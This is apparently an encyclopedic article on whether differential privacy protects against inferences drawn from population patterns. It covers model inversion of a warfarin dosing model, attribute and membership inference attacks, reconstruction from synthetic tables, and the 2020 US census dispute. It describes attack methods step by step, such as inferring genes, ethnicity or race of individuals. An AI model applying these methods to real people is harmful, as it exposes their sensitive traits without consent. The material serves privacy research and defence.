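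### Predictive privacy

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff goes further and treats such predictions as violations in their own right. In *The Predictive Privacy Project*, he says a person's predictive privacy is violated when someone predicts sensitive information about them against their will and without their knowledge, by matching what is known about them with data from many other people. The project's examples include credit scoring, automated job selection and prices that vary from customer to customer.

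The argument depends on what *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2021) calls the "prediction gap". A statistical model contains knowledge about the group of people who supplied its training data. A company crosses the gap when it uses this knowledge to make a claim about a particular person and treats them accordingly. Even if the training data is anonymous and everyone in it agreed to its use, the person the claim is about has not agreed to anything. Mühlhoff concludes that data protection has to be a collective matter. A second article with the same main title, *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023), proposes regulating "prediction power", the ability of platform companies to make such predictions about almost anyone.

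Adding noise to the training process or to published statistics would not keep companies from predicting people's secrets. *Inferential or Differential* (Wang, Wang et al., 2012) gives the example of a hospital that answers questions about how many of its patients fit a description. An observer who knows that Alice is a patient and where she lives asks how many women from that area are in the database and how many of them have HIV. If the answers are 100 and 99, Alice very probably has HIV, and removing her record would barely change that conclusion.

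Wang and colleagues then add Laplace noise to both answers, with ε = 0.1 for each, and argue that the observer can still estimate the share of women with HIV. By their formula, the estimate's precision depends heavily on the size of the group. With 100 women, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so it is imprecise. The standard deviation falls to about 2 points with 1,000 women and about 0.2 with 10,000. The models that worry Mühlhoff learn from large groups, where the noise makes little difference.

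The usual objection is that a ban on predictions would also block useful knowledge, such as the link between smoking and lung cancer. A partial answer is a rule that would let researchers find and publish a pattern but forbid companies to apply it to a person without that person's permission. A regulator could enforce this rule on a model that sits on a company's computers and estimates the probability of a trait from 170 likes. The rule would be harder to enforce for the smoking link, because anyone who knows about it can apply it to any smoker they meet.

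Wang and colleagues try to preserve both privacy and usefulness by setting a separate limit on how confident an observer can be about each sensitive fact. A data holder might let observers be fairly sure that someone has flu while keeping their certainty about HIV low. The data holder splits the records into small groups and publishes the diseases in each group without showing who has which. If a group of two has one case of cancer and one of HIV, an observer who finds Alice in it can put the chance of either at only 50%. No limit can be lower than the disease's overall frequency in the data, since observers can already use that frequency to make a prediction about everyone in it. The method also protects only against observers with particular kinds of outside knowledge.

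### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), propose regulating predictions without banning them. They argue that people have some control over the data they hand over but very little over the conclusions that organisations draw from it. Because those conclusions are what affect people's reputations and opportunities, they say, rules about collecting data miss much of the harm.

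The proposed right applies to high-risk inferences. These invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify because they are predictions or opinions, and feed into important decisions. Before using one, an organisation would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision in question;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

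Anyone affected could later challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

A bank that used Facebook likes to predict whether loan applicants' marriages would last might fail on all three points. The right is narrower than predictive privacy, because an organisation that can justify a prediction may make it even against the person's will. The right applies however the organisation trained its model, so a bank that used differential privacy would still have to justify the prediction.

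The accuracy requirement protects reputations better than it protects privacy. A retailer whose pregnancy predictions are right 95% of the time meets this requirement more easily than one whose predictions are right 60% of the time, but it also intrudes on far more customers who really are pregnant. Most of the protection for privacy must therefore come from the other two requirements, which depend on what a court or regulator finds acceptable. The right to challenge an inference also helps only people who know the inference was made.

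### Why one person's refusal does not help

Tschantz and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces to show why individual choice offers so little protection. Yilun Wang and Kosinski had built the model from more than 35,000 photographs on an American dating website. Shown one photograph of a gay man and one of a heterosexual man, it picked out the gay man 81% of the time, or 91% with five photographs of each. Later researchers disputed how much of this accuracy came from the shape of the face rather than grooming, lighting and other features of the pictures. John Leuner found in 2019 that a model could do better than chance even with heavily blurred photographs. The source of the clue matters less to the people in the pictures than that the prediction often succeeds.

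If the researchers had trained this model with differential privacy, each contributor would know that their own photograph had almost no influence on the result. But anyone with the model could still predict a person's orientation from a photograph, whether or not that person had contributed. Tschantz and colleagues add that someone with the right background knowledge might adapt the model to predict health risks. A person deciding whether to take part would have to guess at such uses, and Dwork and Naor's theorem rules out a promise that there will be none.

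If the person decides that the risk is too great, refusing to take part does almost nothing to reduce it. To reduce it much, they would have to persuade other people to refuse as well.

A great many people would have to refuse to contribute their data before such predictions became much less accurate. Suppose that 30% of people with a particular feature have a certain trait, and that researchers estimate this share from 10,000 contributors. Their estimate will be within about 0.9 percentage points of the true share 95% of the time. If nine in ten contributors refuse, it will still be within about 2.8 points 95% of the time, as long as those who refuse are similar to those who don't. Models that combine thousands of features lose more accuracy when they have less data. Even so, a campaign would have to reach most potential contributors, and each of them would know that their own decision hardly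 mattered.

This problem exists even without differential privacy, because one photograph among 35,000 has little effect on a general pattern in ordinary training. Differential privacy removes the other reason for refusing, the fear that the model will reveal something specific to one's own record. Tschantz and colleagues therefore think that one person deciding whether to take part should consider the effect of a single record, while the contributors as a group should consider everything the output allows others to infer. They leave open whether the value at stake for the group is privacy or something else.

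### Whether the guarantee makes such models easier to build

Supporters and critics of differential privacy agree that it may reassure people and make them more willing to contribute data. Dwork counts this reassurance as an advantage, and Tschantz and colleagues expect people to need less encouragement, such as payment, if the consequences of contributing are small. Mühlhoff, in *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, sees a danger in the same effect and calls predictive and differential privacy "antagonists". A company can truthfully tell its users that their data are safe, collect more of them, and build a better model for sorting everyone else. Mühlhoff adds that industry seems to promote differential privacy to keep discriminatory business models viable as privacy rules become stricter.

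The argument about contributors is sound, but its importance depends on how a company gets its data. Kosinski and colleagues relied on volunteers, who might be reassured by a promise of privacy. Wang and Kosinski took their photographs from public profiles, so they did not need to reassure anyone. Differential privacy also makes some models harder to build, because the noise reduces accuracy, especially when training data are limited. Mühlhoff's claim about the industry's motives is harder to assess, because a company could adopt differential privacy to protect either its users or its business.

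### McSherry's challenge

McSherry distinguishes a person's own secrets from secrets about that person. He doubts that people normally mean protection against inference when they talk about privacy, or that they would want such protection. According to Tschantz and colleagues, McSherry calls this protection "forgettability", after the European right to be forgotten, and challenged critics of differential privacy to justify the view that forgettability is a form of privacy. As of 2019, Tschantz and colleagues knew of no work that explicitly responded to the challenge.

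In 2021 the philosopher Lauritz Munch defended what he called the "symmetry thesis". If one person uses an X-ray device to learn a fact about someone, and another learns the same fact by statistical inference, Munch sees no good reason to think that the two cases differ with respect to privacy. On his view, if using the device violates a right to privacy, so does the inference, even though it uses other people's data. This is the most direct answer to McSherry, because it appeals to a case that most people already regard as a violation.

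Mainz defends the opposite view, the "Inference Principle", that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. The argument borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which people are entitled to whatever they acquire by just steps from a just starting point. If Tim knows that Jones drives a pickup truck, because Jones wanted him to know, and also knows that pickup owners tend to vote Republican, he may conclude that Jones probably does too. Tim might be unable to avoid forming this belief, and Mainz thinks it would be very strange to require him to forget either fact. On this view, X-ray cases seem objectionable because the observer obtains the information illegitimately.

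Mainz does not claim to have refuted Munch, and accepts that an inference can reduce someone's privacy without violating a right. The principle also may not apply if Tim asks Smith for two harmless facts, knowing that together they reveal a third that Smith wants to hide, because Tim may have obtained them by deception. Many of the predictions that people object to raise the same issue, since few users in 2013 could have known what their likes revealed. Mainz replies that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online. That may be true, but hardly anyone can tell which inferences will follow from a particular like, and people with shadow profiles may have shared nothing.

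False predictions make it harder to say what kind of wrong is involved. The 190 heterosexual men in the earlier example have lost no secret, yet the prediction could harm them as much as it harms the 40 gay men. Some legal theorists count spreading falsehoods about someone as a violation of privacy, but Mainz finds it strange to count a mere false belief as one. The harm to these men looks more like unfair treatment. Dwork and Mulligan (2013) argue in *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair* that unfairness is often the real problem with sorting people by their data. They cite work on Adnostic, a system that targets advertisements without revealing users' browsing to advertisers. Its designers described privacy as the dominant concern about targeted advertising, but a system can protect privacy and still show well-paid jobs mainly to men.

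If the wrong is discrimination or misuse, rules about decisions would deal with it more directly than rules about predictions. A law could forbid employers to act on a suspected pregnancy, however the suspicion arose. Mühlhoff's principle is partly of this kind, since it is described as protection against unfair treatment and against harm to autonomy, dignity and well-being from the use of predicted information. But rules on use do not cover every case. A teenager whose family learns of her pregnancy from a retailer's coupons has suffered no discrimination, but she would probably say that the retailer had violated her privacy.

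*Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (2025) takes a position between McSherry and the critics. It accepts that privacy harms will increasingly come from predictions, including those made by systems not designed to do harm, and it counts informal human judgements as predictions as well as software output. But it treats a prediction as a violation only if the prediction departs from the demographic patterns in the data, and it proves that every differentially private release meets this privacy standard. A face model that only reproduced a pattern in the population would therefore meet the standard, but using it on an unwilling stranger would still violate Mühlhoff's principle.

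## Do models reveal more about the people they were trained on than about others?

However one defines a loss of privacy, experiments can measure how much of an inference about a person comes from that person's own record and how much comes from a pattern among other people.

### Three success rates

Suppose an attacker uses a trained model and a few known facts about each of many people to guess something else about them, such as a gene variant. Researchers can measure how often the guesses are right in three situations:

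- the people are members, meaning that the developers trained the model on their records;
- the people are non-members from the same population;
- the attacker has no model and relies on other knowledge.

If an attacker guesses correctly for 60% of members of the training set and 57% of non-members, the gap between the groups is 3 percentage points. If the attacker would be right about 40% of either group without the model, the model adds 20 points for members, of which 3 come from their own records and 17 from the pattern in everyone's data. Differential privacy limits only the gap between members and non-members, which cannot exceed (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or 5 points at ε = 0.1 and 46 points at ε = 1. The added noise may also reduce the other 17 points, but the guarantee doesn't require it.

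Statisticians use the term "imputation" for guessing a person's data without access to the model, and survey researchers have used it since the 1970s to fill gaps in their data. How well it works depends on what the attacker already knows, so the same model can help one attacker a lot and another not at all.

### Guessing a gene from a warfarin dose

The best-known measurement comes from *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), which studied models that recommend doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, together with age and height, explain about 54% of the variation in dose. An international consortium collected data on patients at 21 sites in nine countries and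 published a linear regression that predicts the dose from a patient's genes, background and medical history. Fredrikson and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to 2,644 of these patients and kept another 853 for validation.

Their attack runs the model backwards, so they called it model inversion. The attacker knows the dose on which a patient has settled and some background facts, such as age, race, height and weight. The attacker also knows how common each characteristic is among the patients and how large the model's errors usually are, which medical studies often publish. The attack has four steps:

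1. List every complete record that fits the known facts, with each possible gene variant and each possible value of anything else unknown.
2. Feed each record into the model and note the dose that it predicts.
3. Give each record a weight, which is larger if its values are common and if the predicted dose is close to the patient's real dose.
4. Add up the weights of all the records with the same gene variant, and guess the variant with the largest total.

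In symbols, the attacker picks the variant v that maximises

Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × … × p_d(x_d),

where the sum runs over the listed records x that have variant v. Here f(x) is the predicted dose, π(y, f(x)) is the probability that a patient with that prediction really takes dose y, and each p is the frequency of one characteristic.

VKORC1 has three common combinations, G/G, A/G and A/A. Suppose that 36% of patients have G/G, 34% have A/G and 30% have A/A. For someone of the patient's age and build, the model predicts 7, 5 and 3 milligrams a day for these combinations, and its errors have a standard deviation of 2 milligrams. If the patient takes 3 milligrams, the weights are in the ratio 0.049 to 0.206 to 0.300, so the attacker guesses A/A with 54% confidence, although G/G is the most common combination.

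In the real data, always guessing the most common VKORC1 combination would be right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to 58% of the time. A model that Fredrikson and colleagues trained specifically to predict the gene did only about 5 points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the specially trained model beat always guessing the most common variant, which is right 75% of the time. Inverting a model works only if the model captures a strong link between the unknown characteristic and its prediction.

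The attack on VKORC1 was 3 percentage points more accurate for the training patients than for the validation patients, and 4 points better on a score that gives rare variants more weight. The difference persisted on average when the researchers repeated the split a hundred times. So about 3 of the 22 points came from a patient's presence in the training data, and about 19 came from the link between the gene and the dose, which holds for anyone who takes warfarin.

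The 36% baseline makes the model look more revealing than it is, because it assumes an attacker who ignores everything about the patient. Someone who knew the patient's race and dose could do better by reading about warfarin, since by early 2013 more than 50 papers had studied how to predict the dose. The study doesn't show how much of the 22 points such a reader could gain without the model.

### What the noise did to members and to patients

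Fredrikson and colleagues then trained private versions of the model with the functional mechanism, which adds Laplace noise to the error function that a regression minimises and then minimises the noisy function. They trained 100 models at each of five values of ε between 0.25 and 100. At ε of 1 or less, the attack did no better on training patients than on validation patients. At ε = 1, it guessed VKORC1 only about 5 points better than the baseline. The advantage on training patients returned at ε = 5, and as ε approached 20, the attack worked almost as well as against the ordinary model.

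They also simulated a clinical trial to see how the private models would affect patients. They tested three starting doses on each simulated patient, drawn from the validation group: the standard 10 milligrams a day, the ordinary model's recommendation and a private model's recommendation. A physiological model calculated how the patient's blood would respond over 90 days, with the usual adjustments at clinic visits. The researchers then used published figures to work out the risks of stroke, bleeding and death. At ε of 5 or less, the private models were worse than the standard dose, with risks up to 1.26 times as high. They reduced the risk of stroke and death only at ε of 20 or more, where they no longer protected the gene. The size of the harm is uncertain, because trials with real patients had not yet confirmed that genetic information improves dosing.

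Hiding the training patients explains only a small part of the fall in the attack's success. The attack's gain over the baseline dropped by about 17 points, from 22 to 5, but it had done only about 3 points better on training patients than on others. The other 14 points disappeared because the noise blurred the link between the gene and the dose. The doctor's prediction and the attacker's guess both depend on this link, so the noise that thwarted the attacker also put the simulated patients at risk.

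Another private method produced a synthetic dataset from noisy counts. It revealed more about VKORC1 than private regression did at every ε, with guesses up to about 63% correct. The accuracy of the guesses also differed by 4 to 6 points between training and validation patients, even at ε = 0.25. That difference is consistent with the method's guarantee, which at ε = 0.25 allows one record to change an attack's success rate by up to 12 points.

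### A more accurate private model is easier to invert

The loss of accuracy turned out to be largely the fault of the functional mechanism. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, used a simpler method on the same data. They trained the regression normally and added noise to the finished coefficients. To limit the sensitivity of the coefficients, they included a penalty on large ones, which makes the solution more stable. With a penalty of strength λ and n patients, replacing one patient moves the coefficients by a distance of at most

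4ρ/(λn),

where ρ is the steepest rate at which a patient's prediction error can change as the coefficients change. The required noise therefore shrinks as the number of patients grows.

This method gave accurate models even at ε = 0.1, while the functional mechanism needed ε of at least 5. At ε = 0.2 its mean squared error was 1.82, compared with 22.57 for the functional mechanism, and the simulated patients had a much lower risk of stroke, bleeding and death. But the inversion attack also improved, from 35% correct to 45%. (These figures come from a version whose settings the researchers tuned on the data, which a real release could not do for free. A version with settings fixed in advance did almost as well and was almost as easy to invert.)

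The attack's targets were all validation patients, so none of the extra 10 points came from anyone's presence in the training data. The 35% was no better than always guessing the most common combination, which suggests that the functional mechanism protected the gene at this ε by making the model almost useless.

Training on more data had a similar effect. At ε = 0.5, when Wu and colleagues increased the share of the available data used for training from 10% to 90%, the mean squared error fell from 5.05 to 2.9 and the attack's success rose from 36% to 40%.

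Wu and colleagues argue that this is a general problem. If an attack works on the best possible model for a population, and works better the closer a model comes to it, then any improvement in private training that brings a model closer to the best one also helps the attacker. This applies to VKORC1 but not to CYP2C9, because the attack on CYP2C9 fails even without noise. They see no contradiction with differential privacy, which is a property of the training process, while inversion exploits the trained model. They call the implications for privacy an open question. They say that someone who cares only about differential privacy can ignore the attack, but they also mention anecdotal evidence that some medical professionals are concerned about it.

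*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022), a later analysis of the same data, concludes that adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the coefficients gives meaningful protection against inference of VKORC1 and keeps the dose predictions satisfactory. It compares three models, one for each VKORC1 combination the target might have, and measures how well an attacker can tell from the noisy coefficients which model produced them. This measures only what the target's own record reveals. The attack that Wu and colleagues ran uses the general link between gene and dose, which is practically the same in all three models. Both results can therefore be correct, though they appear to conflict, and a hospital that read only the later one might wrongly conclude that nobody could use its model to guess a patient's genes.

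Researchers have since used the name model inversion for other attacks. According to *Reducing Risk of Model Inversion Using Privacy-Guided Training* (2020), Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart developed a version in 2015 that uses the confidence scores a model gives with its predictions, and others extended the idea to deep neural networks in 2019.

### Membership advantage and attribute advantage

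*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) formally defines measures for comparing members with non-members. Membership advantage is the share of members that an attack correctly labels as members, minus the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. Attribute advantage is an attack's accuracy in guessing a characteristic of members, minus its accuracy for non-members. The warfarin model's attribute advantage for VKORC1 was about 3 points, even though the attack beat the baseline by 22.

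They studied how both advantages depend on overfitting, which occurs when a model fits its training data much better than new data. They proved that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for membership inference.

They also built an attribute attack out of a membership test. The attacker fills in the target's record with each possible value of the unknown characteristic and checks which versions the test identifies as training examples. If several pass, the attacker picks the most common of those values. The test can help only if the target's record was in the training data, so this kind of attack fails when membership inference fails. A small ε limits the attacker's advantage in both membership and attribute inference.

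Attribute advantage excludes whatever an attack can do equally well to members and non-members. This matches McSherry's view that conclusions from population patterns are "science" and not a privacy threat. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) cites his 2016 blog post *Statistical inference considered harmful* for that view. It also cites Graham Cormode's opposing argument from 2011 that a model creates a privacy risk if it lets someone draw more accurate conclusions about a person, whether or not that person was in the data. Cormode had shown that a differentially private classifier could accurately predict people's sensitive attributes.

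Jayaraman and Evans take a position between the two. They say that releasing a model adds no risk if an attacker already knows the population well enough to make the same guesses without it. If the population's patterns are not public, a model that reveals them does create a risk, even though it reveals nothing specific to the people in its training data. The most important comparison is therefore with how well the attacker would do without the model.

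### Attacks compared with imputation

Jayaraman and Evans tested this with 925,128 patient records from Texas hospitals and 1,676,013 records from a 2019 US Census Bureau survey. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 records from each dataset. The hospital model predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had, and the survey model predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000 a year.

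They began with attacks that only query the model, including previously published ones. For imputation, they trained a separate network on different records from the same population to predict the sensitive characteristic from a person's other characteristics. Imputation was right about the ethnicity of 72% of the hospital patients, the same as always guessing that a patient is not Hispanic. Three attacks were right only 58% to 64% of the time. The best attack reached 74%, but it combined the model's answers with the probabilities from imputation. Jayaraman and Evans concluded that the earlier attacks revealed nothing that an attacker could not learn without the model.

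They then designed an attack for someone who has the model's internal parameters, such as anyone who downloads a published model. The attacker uses records with known ethnicity to find the ten neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with being Hispanic. Targets who strongly activate these neurons are probably Hispanic. The table shows how many of the 100 most likely candidates among 10,000 members were Hispanic. Choosing 100 members at random would have found 28.

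| Attacker's method | With 5,000 other records | With 500 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Imputation and the model's answers | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| Imputation and the model's neurons | 64 | 51 | 50 |

The model barely helped the attacker with 5,000 records, but it doubled the number of correct guesses for the attacker with 50, because it had learned the pattern that 50 records were too few to reveal.

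Even for the well-informed attacker, the neurons pointed to some people whom imputation missed. On average, 76 hospital patients were unlikely to be Hispanic according to imputation but very likely to be Hispanic according to the neurons. About 39 of them were Hispanic, so these guesses were right about half the time. To find out whether the patients' own records were responsible, Jayaraman and Evans deleted the records of the 39 and retrained the model. About 23 of them remained just as exposed, and about 11 others became exposed for the first time. The remaining 16 of the 39 may have been exposed because of their own records, but random variation between training runs could also explain the change.

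Training with differential privacy did not help either. At ε = 1, the hospital model's accuracy on new patients fell from 46% to 30%, yet the attack on its neurons worked about as well as before. In the survey data, where the attackers looked for Asian respondents, the share of correct guesses rose from 85% to 88%. The ten most informative neurons had become more strongly correlated with being Asian, possibly as a side effect of the noise. The privacy guarantee still held in the hospital data, where the attack guessed correctly for 49% of the members it chose and 48% of the non-members it chose, an attribute advantage of 1 point. But the attack on the same private model had a 22-point advantage over imputation from 50 records.

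In the warfarin study, the noise that hid the members also weakened the pattern, so differential privacy seemed to defend against both kinds of inference. Jayaraman and Evans found a case in which the noise hid the members but left the pattern the attacker relied on intact. Patients in their data would have gained almost no protection by withholding their records. They see only two ways to reduce this kind of risk: restricting access to the model and using technical means to limit what it discloses.

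### Reconstruction from synthetic tables

Many organisations now publish synthetic data, a table of artificial records that resembles the real one, instead of the real table or a model. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, tested 14 attacks on 13 ways of producing such tables or altering real ones. The attacker has the published table and a few facts about a person, such as age, sex and education, and tries to fill in the rest of the person's record. They note that one of their best attacks does essentially the same thing as a standard tool for filling gaps in medical data. Their team won a 2025 competition on such attacks run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

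They measured the attacker's success on people in the original data and on others from the same population. In one experiment, the original data were 1,000 records from a US census sample, and the attacker knew everything about each target except whether their income was high or low. The scores below count correct guesses but give more weight to the rarer answer, so uninformed guessing scores 50.

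| How the published table was made | People in the data | Other people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records, with the rarest removed | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| Real records, with some values swapped | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| Diffusion model (TabDDPM) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Statistical generator (Synthpop) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| Differentially private generator (MST), ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
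| The same private generator, ε = 1000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |

Altered real tables exposed the people in them most, because many of their original records survived. TabDDPM, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records, exposed them almost as much, even though every record it produced was artificial. Synthpop revealed about as much as TabDDPM about people outside the data, but almost nothing extra about the people in it. Golob and colleagues argue that the overall score shows what an attacker learns about a person, which can harm them whether or not they were in the data. The gap between people in the data and people outside it shows whether that information comes from the published table or from a pattern in the population.

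For the six differentially private generators, the gap was never significantly above zero, even at ε = 1000. The guarantee permits almost any leak at that level, so it cannot explain why there was no significant gap. A small average gap also doesn't rule out that the generated table reveals the records of a few people.

Differential privacy also lowered the score for people outside the data, from about 72 with Synthpop to about 55. As in the warfarin study, the noise removed part of the general pattern along with information about individuals. In a larger test with 10,000 records, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 increased the attackers' average score by 6 to 11 points, depending on the generator, but raising it from 10 to 1000 changed the score by between −1 and 3 points. Golob and colleagues think that above an ε of about 10, the attacker is limited by how much detail the generators can represent,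 not by the noise. They have not tested generators trained with DP-SGD, which can represent much more.

Adding data lowered attack scores in some tests and raised them in others. When the researchers increased a table of health records from 1,000 people to 100,000, one attack's score on TabDDPM fell from 75 to 48, which they attribute to weaker memorisation of each person. On the real records with the rarest removed, the same attack's score rose from 59 to 87 as the table grew, because fewer combinations of characteristics were rare enough to remove.

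Average scores also hide large differences between people. With TabDDPM, the attack was 3.4 times as successful on the tenth of people with the most unusual known characteristics as on everyone else. American Indians and Alaska Natives made up 1.1% of the data, and the attack was about seven times as successful on them as on white people, because few artificial records share a rare combination of characteristics. Removing rare records reversed this pattern for the smallest groups, but left Black people twice as exposed as white people. With the private generator at ε = 1, the risk was low and nearly even across groups.

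## The dispute over the 2020 United States census

The experiments in the previous section compared people whose records went into a model with people whose records did not. A census covers nearly every resident, so it leaves almost nobody for the second group. When the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 count, people therefore argued about how much an outsider could have learned about a resident from the neighbours' answers alone. They also argued about accuracy, since the counts determine electoral districts. The dispute later reached the courts and led to a federal ban on the method.

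### What the Bureau has to keep confidential

Title 13 of the US Code forbids the Bureau to publish anything that would let someone identify the data a particular person supplied. In 2020 these data included each resident's age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity and relationship to the householder. They are less sensitive than medical records, but a landlord could use them to learn that more people live in a flat than the lease allows. The Bureau publishes the data as counts, some for census blocks, the smallest areas it uses.

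Kifer and colleagues distinguish privacy, a person's ability to control access to information about themselves, from confidentiality, an agency's ability to prevent disclosure of what it has collected. Title 13 concerns confidentiality. A guess about someone based only on other people's answers does not obviously violate Title 13, and the Bureau's defenders rely heavily on this point.

In 1990, 2000 and 2010 the Bureau protected its tables by swapping records. It picked some households, especially those that stood out in their area, and exchanged their records with those of similar households nearby. Swapped households had the same number of adults and children, so every block kept its exact total and voting-age population, but its racial make-up could change. The Bureau kept the share of swapped households secret because it would have helped an attacker. Outsiders therefore couldn't calculate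 how much protection swapping gave or how much error it caused.

### Rebuilding the 2010 records

Suppose that a block has three residents and that the published tables give these facts:

- The residents are a man of 40, a woman of 40 and a girl of 9.
- Two residents are white and one is Asian.
- One adult is white and one is Asian.
- The only Asian resident is male.

The third fact means that the girl is white, and the fourth means that the man is Asian and the woman is white. A reader can work out all three records from tables that contain only counts.

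Researchers at the Bureau used about six billion of the statistics published from the 2010 census to reconstruct 308.7 million records covering the whole country, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Of these, 46% matched a confidential record exactly, and 71% matched when age could be off by one year. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* describes the old protection as roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses.

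The reconstructed records had no names, so the researchers searched commercial databases for people with the same block, sex and age. They found names for about 138 million records, and a check against the confidential data confirmed 52 million of them, equivalent to about 17% of the population. An outsider could not have made that check, and on these figures would have been wrong about most of the matches if they had trusted them all.

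### How many matches chance would produce

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that the Bureau's experiment had no control group. They filled simulated blocks with people drawn at random from the national distribution of age and sex. Then they drew another random age and sex for each block and found a match there in 52.6% of cases. Guessing that everyone on a block belongs to its most common racial and ethnic group would be right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two gives 40.9%, not far below the 46% the Bureau reported. Ruggles and Van Riper concluded that the experiment had not shown a credible threat.

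The critics were right to ask for a baseline, but theirs overstates how well random guessing would do. It tests one guess per block and counts the guess as correct if it fits any resident. An attacker who has to produce a full list of residents can match each resident only once, so a list of random guesses would do worse. The baseline is also an average, which hides differences between people. Guessing the most common racial group is right for most people, but it fails for those who differ from their neighbours, whose race an outsider could not have guessed.

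John Abowd, who had led the adoption of differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, examined this group with colleagues in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). They found that an attacker using only published data could verify that every record was correct in 70% of blocks, which held 97 million people. In these blocks, the attack inferred race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for the 3.4 million people who were unique in their age and sex and did not belong to their block's most common group. These people are far fewer than 52 million, but they are better evidence of a breach, because guessing from their neighbours' answers would have given the wrong group.

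### How the Bureau added noise in 2020

The new system works on counts of people by race, ethnicity, voting age and type of residence. It has three steps:

1. Count the people in each category for the nation, every state, every county and so on down to the block.
2. Add random whole numbers to the counts, drawn from a version of the bell curve that has no fractions.
3. Starting with the nation and working down, find whole numbers that are close to the noisy counts, are never negative and add up correctly, so that the counties in a state sum to the state.

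The Bureau published exact figures for the total population of each state and, for each block, the number of housing units and the number and type of group quarters, such as prisons and student halls. The differential privacy guarantee does not cover these figures. The state totals determine how many House of Representatives seats and Electoral College votes each state gets, so differential privacy had no effect on either.

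The third step causes no loss of privacy beyond what the exact figures reveal, but it can bias the results. Suppose that five blocks have no Asian residents and that their noise is +2, −1, 0, −2 and +1. The noisy counts sum to zero. Replacing the negative ones with zero raises the sum to 3, and because the total for the area has to stay about the same, about three people must be removed from the counts for blocks where Asian residents do live. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested a trial version in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* and found that it systematically undercounted people in precincts that were mixed by race or by party.

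The Bureau responded to such complaints by adding less noise. The trial version of April 2021 had a total ε of 12.2, and the redistricting data published that August had a total of 19.61. In a 2024 evaluation, Kenny and several of the same colleagues found that the new system was about as accurate as swapping. Its errors were generally no larger than those from other sources, such as people the census missed, though they could matter in places with small populations.

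The ε of 19.61 is the sum of 17.14 for the data on people and 2.47 for the data on housing units, with a δ of one in ten billion. The ε of 10.6 that Kulynych and colleagues analysed covers only the state-level tables. Adding the ε values for the nation, states, counties and smaller areas would give far more than 17.14. The Bureau tracked privacy loss with a related measure, ρ (rho), in which the losses from bell-curve noise add up. Since ε grows roughly with the square root of ρ, a geographic level that receives about a third of the total ρ has an ε well over half of the total. The Bureau later released other 2020 census tables with their own privacy budgets, so 19.61 does not cover the whole census.

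Taken literally, an ε of 19.61 lets one person's answers make a published result about 300 million times more likely. More exact analyses of the same noise give much lower limits on risk, as an earlier section explained, but they do not show that the risk is small.

### Predicting race from a surname and an address

Kenny and colleagues also tested whether the new system would stop people from working out a person's race. They used a standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which researchers and courts use when they have names and addresses but no record of race. It combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the person's block.

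Suppose that a state is 75% white and 25% Black, and that 60% of the people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. A voter with this surname lives on a block of 50 people, of whom 40 are Black and 10 are white. For each group, the method multiplies the group's share of the surname by its share of the block and divides by its share of the state:

- Black: 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.25 = 1.28
- white: 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.75 = 0.16

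The estimated chance that the voter is Black is 1.28/(1.28 + 0.16), or 88.9%. The table shows how the estimate changes with the block's counts.

| Counts for the voter's block | Estimated chance that the voter is Black |
|---|---|
| 40 Black, 10 white (exact) | 88.9% |
| 39 Black, 10 white (the voter, who is Black, left out) | 88.6% |
| 38 Black, 12 white (after noise) | 86.4% |
| 2 Black, 48 white (the voter moves to another block) | 7.7% |

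Kenny and colleagues applied the method to about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records race, so they could check the predictions. They made one set of predictions with the 2010 census data, which swapping had protected, and two with versions of the same data protected by the new system. For the three main racial and ethnic groups, predictions from the new data were as accurate as those from the old. They concluded that the new data "may not provide universal privacy protection".

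Dwork and nine other experts replied with the open letter *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* on June 3, 2021. They accepted the result but not the conclusion drawn from it. They argued that the method predicts race the way a study of smoking predicts a stranger's risk of cancer. It uses a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, and its prediction changes if the person moves or takes another name. Differential privacy lets researchers learn such relationships, so they took the equal accuracy to show that the new data were fit for use.

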